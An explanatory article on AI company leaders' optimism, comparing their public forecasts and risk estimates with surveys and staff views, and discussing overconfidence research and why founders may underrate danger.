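# Leader optimism and safety decisions in AI companies

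## What does it mean for the leader of an AI company to be optimistic?

An AI developer is a company that builds and releases advanced general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, or AI systems such as self-driving cars. Its leaders decide how much to spend on safety and when to release a product. They make these decisions before anyone knows how capable the next system will be or how much harm it could do, so they act on beliefs. Optimism here means assigning a higher chance to good outcomes than some stated benchmark does. The benchmark might be other forecasters, the company's own staff, or what later happened, and an optimist in this sense may well be right.

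### Optimistic about what?

A timeline belief is a belief about how soon AI will reach a stated level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published rules for handling catastrophic risk, describes one such level as models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. An executive who expects such a model before 2029 holds a timeline belief.

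A safety belief concerns how likely AI is to cause serious harm and how well people can prevent it. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company behind ChatGPT was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. That comes close to a safety belief, although people can plan for a worse outcome than they expect. OpenAI explains in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated some models as past a danger threshold only because it could not rule this out.

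A readiness belief is the narrower belief that a particular model or product is fit to release. Under the same framework, OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Whoever accepts the justification holds a readiness belief about that model with a specific set of safeguards.

These beliefs don't always go together. For example, a leader may expect very powerful AI within three years and be frightened of it. People often call short timelines "optimistic", which is accurate about technical progress, but short timelines may also leave less time for safety work. Suppose that learning to control a very powerful system takes five years of research. A leader who expects the system in eight years thinks there are three years to spare, while one who expects it in three years thinks the research will finish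 two years late, even if they agree on how hard the problem is. The second leader may also have more reason to start spending on safety now. You therefore learn very little from hearing someone called "an AI optimist" unless you know which belief is meant.

A company can also release a model while its leaders are pessimistic about safety. Anthropic's policy allows the company to go ahead even if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, partly on the ground that its own models add little to the danger other developers' systems already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, treats the company's public risk reports as a way to signal that industry-level risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This reasoning may be sound or self-serving,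 and every developer in a race could offer some version of it, so a release is weak evidence that the person who approved it thinks AI is safe.

### Who decides

Before releasing a model, OpenAI staff test whether it has reached a threshold of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, receives their findings and a report on the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. An internal check like this, which a model must pass before release, is called a release review. Anthropic bases its decisions on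 a risk report, published every three to six months, that staff experts draft and colleagues criticize. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report when the argument about other developers' risks plays a major part in going ahead.

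Both companies set out these steps in published safety frameworks, and OpenAI's governance framework also serves to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The companies write and amend the frameworks themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. According to Anthropic's list of updates, a change in April 2026 gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report. Companies can also reorganize the staff who do the work. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Ordinarily, then, staff supply the evidence and a few executives decide based on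 their beliefs about readiness.

### When optimism is a mistake

Suppose a chief executive gives a new model a 90 percent chance of getting through its first year without a serious incident, and the safety staff say 70 percent. The chief executive is more optimistic, but the year's outcome would not refute either forecast. Given enough cases, one can check whether a person is calibrated, meaning that things they call 90 percent likely happen about nine times in ten. Chief executives rarely supply enough cases. Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, note that many managerial decisions come up too seldom for managers to learn much from them. They also argue that competition for top jobs can favor biased candidates.

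Overconfidence is confidence that the evidence does not justify, so unlike optimism, it is an error by definition. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separated three forms that researchers had often treated as one.

Overestimation is thinking that your ability, control or chance of success is greater than it is. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right, when she got three, has overestimated. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you are better than others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is trusting your information more than its quality warrants. Researchers test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. The ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

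For an AI company, overestimation might mean overrating the chance of keeping the next model under control, and overplacement might mean wrongly believing the company is more careful than its rivals. A leader who forecasts "two to three years" when the evidence supports "two to fifteen" is overprecise. Pessimists can also be overprecise, by being too sure of disaster.

A person can make one of these mistakes without making the others. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their own performance but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they adjust both guesses toward what they expected beforehand, especially the guess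 about others.

Suppose you expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and that the quiz's difficulty, your personal luck or skill, and the error in your gut feeling about your score afterwards all vary by the same amount. By the rules of probability, you should then move two-thirds of the way from 5 toward your gut feeling when guessing your own score, and one-third of the way when guessing someone else's. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets 8, you will on average guess 7 for yourself and 6 for the others. If it is hard and everyone gets 2, you will on average guess 3 for yourself and 4 for the others.

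Making a very capable AI system safe looks more like the hard quiz. The theory therefore predicts that leaders will overrate their own chances without also overrating their company against its rivals. Quiz-takers have no investors to persuade, so the prediction may not hold for leaders, but evidence of overestimation still cannot be used as evidence of overplacement. Moore and Healy also cite studies in which people overestimate rare dangers, including their own risk of dying in the coming year, so we can't assume that leaders will underrate a small chance of catastrophe just because they are human.

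Overprecision also differs from optimism about the underlying odds. Two executives might agree that one release in twenty goes badly and on how often safety tests come back clean, yet disagree about how much a clean test should reassure them. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, models such disagreements mathematically and shows that when a calibrated person would respond too weakly to the evidence, an organization can gain by hiring someone who reads too much into it. One of Espitia's examples is a manager who is reluctant to give low rewards to a subordinate who deserves them. When employer and employee want the same thing, reading too much into the evidence only does harm.

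### How researchers measure it

Finance researchers can't directly observe how likely a chief executive thinks various outcomes are, so they infer it from what executives do with their own money. The usual proxy comes from *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004). Large American companies have long paid their chief executives partly in stock options, which give the holder the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares trade at $140, the option is 40 percent "in the money". Once the option has vested, usually within four or five years, the executive can take that profit at any time.

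A cautious chief executive should exercise profitable stock options early and invest the proceeds elsewhere, because so much of what they have depends on one firm. Executives cannot sell the options to someone else, their contracts forbid them to bet against the company's stock, and their reputation and next job depend on how the company does. An outside investor with money spread over many companies has less to lose by waiting for the shares to rise further. On this reasoning, an executive who keeps a very profitable option into its final year is unusually optimistic about the company's future under their leadership.

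Malmendier and Tate applied the idea to 477 large American firms between 1980 and 1994. Their "Longholder" test flags chief executives who ever held an option into its last year. It flagged 85 of 661, and the median option held that long was 253 percent in the money. Later versions count only options at least 40 percent in the money at the start of the final year. A looser test, "Holder 67", flags executives who at least twice left options unexercised that were at least 67 percent in the money in their fifth year. It flagged 58 of the 113 who had the opportunity.

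The option-based measure detects overestimation but not overprecision. Overprecision would, if anything, make executives less likely to keep their options, because an option seems less worth keeping to someone who underestimates how much the share price can swing.

The evidence counts against inside information, the most obvious of the other reasons a chief executive might hold on to options. If late holders knew good news that was not yet public, they should have profited from waiting, and on average they did not. Those who held past the 67 percent threshold did better than they would have by exercising and buying the S&P 500 index only 45.86 percent of the time. They also tended to hold late repeatedly, whereas one would expect good news to come and go.

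Other explanations are harder to dismiss. An executive might hold options to signal faith in the company to investors. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) adds that less risk-averse executives may wait in order to postpone tax, that some executives can hedge their holdings, and that some boards forbid them to exercise. Malmendier and Tate answer the points about tax, signaling and risk tolerance mainly by looking at how the companies invested. Firms with flagged chief executives tied their investment more closely to their available cash, which fits a leader who thinks the market undervalues the company and is therefore reluctant to issue new shares. Postponing tax would not produce that pattern, and signaling or a taste for risk should weaken it. This reply is reasonable but slightly circular, because much of the support for the measure comes from the theory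 it was built to test.

Kaplan and colleagues had better information about personality than most researchers because they used four-hour interviews with candidates for senior management, 67 of whom went on to run public companies. Longholders scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and general ability, so some of them may simply have misjudged when to exercise their options. The Longholder measure still helped to predict investment after the researchers controlled for ability, which suggests that it reflects more than ability, though only nine of the 67 were Longholders.

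Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek report a more damaging result in *Does CEO’s Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, an undated working paper. If holding options late reflects a lasting trait, executives should do it at every firm they lead. Of 35 chief executives who had served at two firms, 57 percent counted as overconfident at one and not at the other. Random classification with the same odds at both firms would produce a mismatch about half the time at most. Executives tended to hold their options at firms with strong growth prospects and to exercise them at weaker ones. The sample is small, and the test used a version of Holder 67 because too few people could be followed long enough for the stricter measure. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer one executive's personality from their option holdings. The measure is probably more useful for averages over hundreds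 of firms.

Another measure, described in *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015), compares the number of press articles that use words like "confident" or "optimistic" about a chief executive with the number that use words like "cautious" or "steady". The counts tend to agree with the option-based measure, but they must also reflect the executive's public image. Other researchers check how often a company's earnings forecasts turned out too high. Surveys are the most direct method. In one that ran from 2001 to 2011, American chief financial officers gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the stock market's return, and the actual return fell within those ranges 36 percent of the time. This is clear overprecision, though about the market rather than the officers' own firms.

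The option-based measure is hard to apply to AI companies because it needs public records of which options executives hold and when they exercise them, and these records come from companies with listed shares. According to the OECD summary, OpenAI was still preparing to list in August 2026. A deeper problem is that an option is a bet on the share price. A chief executive who expected the company to grow enormously could hold every option until it expired and still think there was a fair chance that the company's products would do terrible harm.

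## How optimistic are the leaders of AI companies, and can anyone tell?

Stock options provide little evidence of how dangerous AI leaders think their products are, so most of the evidence comes from what the leaders have said. They have made many statements, some with numerical estimates, and the dates of a few of their forecasts have already passed.

Many of these statements are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which means AI that far surpasses them. There is no agreed test for either, so some of the forecasts are hard to score.

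### How soon, and how dangerous

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a summit in India in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only "a couple of years" away. He added that by the end of 2028, data centers could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them. He also conceded that he could be wrong, according to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026). No other speaker gave as aggressive a timeline, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, questioned at the same event whether current AI designs could reach AGI.

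Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years and gives it a 90 percent chance within ten, according to *We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a reader's notes on a February 2026 interview. Elon Musk, who launched xAI in 2023, said in February 2025 that AI smarter than all humans combined would arrive around 2029 or 2030, TIME reported. In April 2026 he testified that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the next year, AP reported in *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gives AI 18 months to automate all white-collar work, according to a Fortune headline listed beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026).

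Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the best-known statement on the danger of AI, a single sentence from May 2023 which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who thought the risk was 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50 percent.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes an interview in which Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he said 25 percent, according to Mint's *25% Chance AI could be catastrophic, 75% chance it could thrive*. A year later he declined to name a figure on CNN, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said a fixed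 percentage makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice", when the risk is very low if people choose the right path and higher than the usual estimates if they choose the wrong one.

Amodei is right that the risk depends on choices, but we can also estimate how likely each choice is. Suppose he thinks the risk is 2 percent on the right path and 40 percent on the wrong one, and that the industry is equally likely to take either. Those estimates imply an overall risk of 21 percent, even if he would rather not give a single figure.

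In February 2025, Musk spoke of a 20 percent chance of "annihilation". *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Musk's usual range as 10 to 20 percent. Altman's recent statements are strongly worded but include no probability. He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to stop development. On November 30, 2026, he wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder at Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

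The leaders of Meta and Microsoft have sounded calmer. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast. The Obsolete Newsletter, which collected these remarks in 2024, points out that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the extinction statement. Suleyman says he is aiming for a "humanist superintelligence" at Microsoft AI, with limits on its autonomy, which suggests he thinks a superintelligence without such limits would be a bad idea.

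### Optimistic compared with whom?

Surveys of AI researchers are the obvious benchmark for leaders' optimism. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) summarizes the largest, in which the group AI Impacts questioned thousands of researchers who had published at a leading AI conference. Their median estimate for when AI would exceed human performance was 2061, and about 40 percent put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. Amodei and Musk expect much faster progress than these researchers do and are more worried than most of them about safety.

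However, 2061 is no longer a sensible baseline for judging leaders' optimism, because an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026.

Field also surveyed 111 experts. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, people in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the industry group had 18 members, so the gaps are only suggestive. Still, Amodei sounds much more like the safety researchers than the industry engineers.

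A company's own staff are a closer benchmark for its leader's optimism. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act on human values), puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026). Amodei's estimate of 25 percent is also above 10 percent, but it includes disasters short of extinction and has no deadline, so the two figures can't show which man is more optimistic.

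Altman's words can be compared with an estimate from an OpenAI board member. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, said in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time unless the industry slows down. He was speaking for himself, not the board, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

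Christiano's 10 percent risk for the coming year is much more alarming than Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years, which works out to about 1 percent a year if the yearly risk stays constant. This roughly tenfold gap narrows somewhat because Christiano's figure is for a takeover, which need not kill everyone. Newspapers tend to print such figures side by side as though they measured the same thing.

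The staff who speak up are also not a random sample, because anyone who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent has little reason to post about it.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a web companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a harsher benchmark. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI executives discuss risks of 10 or 25 percent and carry on. This is a strong argument about how much risk anyone should accept, but it doesn't show that 25 percent is an underestimate. To argue that it is, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge but promises at most a 20 percent chance of trouble. There is indeed no record to go on, but I think that counts against any confident figure, including one near 100 percent.

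*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects to estimating the odds of human extinction from AI at all, because no data support the numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, calls 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that nobody knows how to estimate it. Extinction happens at most once, so nobody can count cases to see whether a forecaster's odds were calibrated, but forecasts of smaller events with deadlines can be checked.

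### Forecasts that have come due

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which meant by September at the latest (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In mid-2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were writing "most of the code at major AI companies", and by late November Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People who dismissed the forecast in March 2025 were probably more wrong than Amodei, but he still missed the date, probably by more than a year, even at a company with every reason to use Claude.

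In January 2025, Altman suggested that AI systems could start working alongside people that year and significantly improve companies' performance, as C# Corner's *OpenAI Shifts Focus to Superintelligence* reports. He was right about the first part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates its own coding agents, which write and edit code by themselves, to 2025 and 2026. The performance gains seem to have come later than he suggested. In November 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is a large effect, but the estimate covers only one AI company.

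According to a Futurism headline, Altman said the main thing he was excited about for 2025 was achieving AGI. This was more of a hope than a forecast. If it counts as a forecast, it was wrong, since industry leaders were still arguing in February 2026 about whether current designs could achieve AGI.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, predicted in November 2023 that AI reasoning was two to three years away. His prediction was correct. By February 2026 an OpenAI model had solved seven of ten research-level mathematics problems that had no published proof, and the Riemann hypothesis was also solved within the period Huang predicted.

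Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that nothing his company or others were working on in the next year was in the ballpark of existential risk. The year passed without a catastrophe, so his prediction also counts as correct, but it is weak evidence that he judged the risk well. Someone who put the year's risk at 5 percent would have given the same outcome a 95 percent chance.

In these five forecasts, leaders predicted what AI would do more accurately than when it would do it, and when they got dates wrong, they predicted them too early. Five forecasts are too few to tell whether anyone is calibrated, especially since some say only that something "could" happen. They also test little besides beliefs about timelines, so Amodei being right about coding doesn't show that he is right about safety.

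More of the leaders' forecasts will be tested. For example, in September 2026 Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If nothing happens by September 2027, he could fairly reply that he was describing what agents might be able to do, not predicting that they would do it, or that the precautions worked.

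### Are they simply optimistic about the technology?

Some leaders of AI companies are clearly optimistic, at least in public. Huang told a reporter that he had never worried about AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. But it would be strange to call Amodei or Musk optimistic, because they give higher odds of disaster than most surveyed researchers do.

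The evidence for this reading would be stronger if leaders gave low odds in private, to people they have no reason to reassure, and if those odds were lower than the ones their own safety staff give. The little evidence that has come out points the other way. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, as saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear privately. An employee at one of the leading companies told The Obsolete Newsletter much the same in about 2023, after discussing it in private with "basically everyone relevant". Both accounts are secondhand, but they come from people in a position to know.

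### "Better us than them"

A leader can be frightened of AI and still think the world is safer if their own company builds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that if Anthropic builds carefully, publishes its safety methods and attracts talented people by behaving well, rivals will copy it, and the overall risk will be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks the company's record supports it.

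Musk gave a similar account of OpenAI's origins. According to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026), he testified that he wanted a counterpoint to Google because he had decided that its co-founder Larry Page did not care enough about AI safety. In 2021 Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they wanted a different approach to making AI safe. Musk then started xAI, and the judge in his case against OpenAI remarked that he was building a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

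At most one company can be the most careful. If several leaders each believe theirs is, most of them are overplacing, or ranking themselves too high relative to others, though we can't tell from this which ones. Moore and Healy's theory predicts that people rank themselves too low on a task this hard, so either the theory is a poor guide to founders or the founders who claim to be the most careful don't fully believe it.

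Amodei's claim could also be wrong even if Anthropic is the most careful company. Suppose that without a newcomer, the first superintelligence would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A newcomer that is twice as careful, with a 10 percent risk, joins and has an even chance of building superintelligence first. The overall risk falls to 15 percent. Now suppose the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises each company's risk by half, to 15 percent for the newcomer and 30 percent for the others. The overall risk is then 22.5 percent, which is higher than it would have been without the newcomer, even though the newcomer is still twice as careful as its rivals.

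Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the disagreement is about how large that effect is compared with Anthropic's good influence on other companies. His main evidence for that influence is that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is his own account, and he has a large stake in its being true. Coxon is more independent. Amodei says that Coxon praised Anthropic as the most responsible company in the industry, but Coxon also wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly". If both judgments are correct, Amodei is right about how his company compares with its rivals but may still be overestimating how safe it is.

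A good test would be to ask leaders privately how likely disaster is if their own company develops advanced AI first, and how likely it is if each rival does. Researchers could then compare their answers with those of evaluators who have worked inside several companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let such evaluators in.

Not every founder thinks this way, and Musk's stated reasoning is closer to resignation than to overplacement. In June 2025 he said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good, but said that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

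### Words for an audience

Altman's public position has changed a lot. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "it's going to be great". In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expect and "matter much less", TIME reported. In autumn 2026 he endorsed calls for the industry to slow down.

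The Obsolete Newsletter attributed the softening up to 2024 to OpenAI having acquired investors, lawyers and regulators to worry about. A reader of the article went further, suggesting that Altman had used fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient. Altman could also have sincerely changed his mind twice as the technology changed, and there was frightening new evidence by late 2026. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

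In 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and The Obsolete Newsletter found that Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company to explicitly call AI an existential risk. The others mostly stressed the benefits. This counts against the general claim that executives talk about extinction to sell their products, because if fear sold AI, most of these leaders were passing up sales.

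Leaders can also have strategic reasons to sound calm. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as the newsletter recounts it, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm, so he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Anyone who discounts Amodei's fears because of his interests should discount Zuckerberg's reassurance at least as much.

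Anthropic gains from sounding worried. Amodei says many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that rules aimed at the largest developers let those companies "close the club behind them". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic described a postponed training run to investors in October 2026 as a business risk, then described the same run to the public in November as safety leadership. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors were rewarding the message.

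However, Altman told Shontell that OpenAI's share offering was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not take place until 2027, which is an odd thing to say if he wanted to excite investors. A cynic could say that safety is a flattering reason to give for a delay with other causes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that some leaders may be neither lying nor fully sincere. In 2015 Altman joked that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be some "great companies" first. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that someone who really pictured everyone they knew dying would say this. They think some executives accept the arguments about the danger in the abstract without expecting anything in particular to happen to them. If so, even a truthful answer about the odds would be a poor guide to what a leader will do.

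### Better evidence than interviews

To tell whether leaders believe what they say or say it for strategic reasons, it would help to compare what they tell different audiences about the same facts. Interviews are bad for this because recruits, investors and officials all hear the same answers, and leaders usually face no penalty for misleading ones.

Private messages are better evidence of what leaders think, because the writer isn't performing for the public and doesn't yet know how events will turn out. In the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyers produced friendly texts between Musk and Zuckerberg, who had once talked publicly of fighting each other in a martial arts match. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) reports that Musk had asked whether Zuckerberg wanted to join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. The texts don't show what either man thinks about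 AI risk, but they are a good reason to distrust what leaders say in public. Messages produced at trial are selective, though, because lawyers pick the ones that help their side.

Witnesses under oath face cross-examination and possible prosecution for lying, and these pressures work best on questions of fact. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes testimony by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one former colleague's account, and she now runs a competing company, but an interview seems unlikely to have produced anything so specific about a release review.

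Testifying under oath deters insincere forecasts much less than false statements of fact, because nobody can prove that Musk doesn't expect superhuman AI next year. His warnings also helped his case, which rested on the claim that OpenAI had abandoned a mission to protect humanity. He brought up the dangers of AI so often that the judge told him the jury had heard enough.

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to buyers, and a false statement can bring legal liability. In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback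 from runaway AI*. Anthropic gave the same warning to investors whose money it wanted, which counts against the idea that the warning is only a story for regulators and recruits.

But lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because a company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving one out than for including it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list also covers damage to Amodei's reputation. A filing like this is therefore good evidence that a company takes a risk seriously enough to disclose it, but it gives little indication of whether its chief executive thinks the chance is 1 percent or 25 percent.

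## Are optimists more likely to found and lead AI companies?

Optimists can be more likely to start companies, and boards can be more likely to promote them, even when everyone involved is sensible and well informed. The result is a selection effect, a difference between a group and the population it came from that is due to who joined or stayed. Nobody seems to have compared the founders of AI companies with people who considered founding one and decided against it, so most of the evidence comes from theory, laboratory experiments and listed companies in other industries.

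### Who founds a company

Suppose a new AI company would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and twenty people are each considering founding one. Their estimates of this risk are right on average but have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall between 12 and 28 percent. All twenty are conscientious, and each will go ahead only if their own estimate is below 10 percent.

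An estimate that low must be at least 10 points, or 1.25 standard deviations, below the true risk. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 11 percent of people will underestimate the risk by at least that much. Any one person will therefore probably stay out, but there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the twenty goes ahead. Those who do go ahead believe, on average, that the risk is near 6 percent, less than a third of the true figure.

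None of these people is an optimist by temperament, and a psychologist who tested all twenty beforehand would find no bias. But if the psychologist interviewed only the founders, she would find that they badly underestimate the danger and sincerely believe their estimates.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that arises when any one of several people, each acting on their own judgment, can take a step that affects everyone. If each person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. In the winner's curse, a similar problem in auctions, the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for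 all, so good intentions do not prevent the problem.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should imagine that their estimate is the most favorable in the group and ask what they would then believe. In the founding example, the twenty might each agree to go ahead only if they see no risk at all. That would cut the chance of anyone founding the dangerous company from 89 percent to about 12 percent. It would also have little downside. If the true risk were 5 percent, which they would all accept, about a quarter of them would see no risk, so at least one would almost certainly still go ahead. This approach is difficult because would-be founders have to know roughly how many others are considering the same step and be humble enough to act on that knowledge.

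The example also assumes that the errors are independent. If all twenty make exactly the same mistake, the chance that anyone goes ahead falls to 11 percent, but if one does, all twenty do. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 53 percent. AI researchers read the same papers and often talk to each other, so their errors are probably partly shared.

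The curse also weakens if founders need other people's consent. If the twenty founders needed a majority vote to go ahead, the chance of approval would be about one in a million. Needing an investor is a much weaker check. Suppose investors make independent estimates of the same quality and apply the same 10 percent limit. With one investor, the chance that some founder goes ahead with funding is about 9 percent. With twenty, it is about 80 percent, because the most optimistic founder only has to find the most optimistic investor. Investors who care about profit and not about disasters would provide no check on safety.

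Another question is who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of AI companies would leave out everyone who stayed away from the industry for that reason.

The main objection is that many historical advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had deferred to others with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their rule would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and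 that past societies may have suppressed dissent so heavily that some rashness was useful. Neither point shows how often rashness helps, but the objection is weaker for a step that could cause irreversible harm, since nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

### Do founders overrate themselves?

The founding example requires only honest mistakes, but founders may also overestimate their own abilities. The best-known laboratory test of this overconfidence is a 1999 experiment by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) explains the experiment's design and reports an attempt to replicate its results.

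In each round, every player started with $10 and chose whether to enter a market that had room for two, four, six or eight people. The best-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and everyone else who entered lost their $10. With room for four, the top entrant made $20 and the fourth made $5. The entrants as a group broke even if five more people entered than the market had room for, and lost money if the excess was larger.

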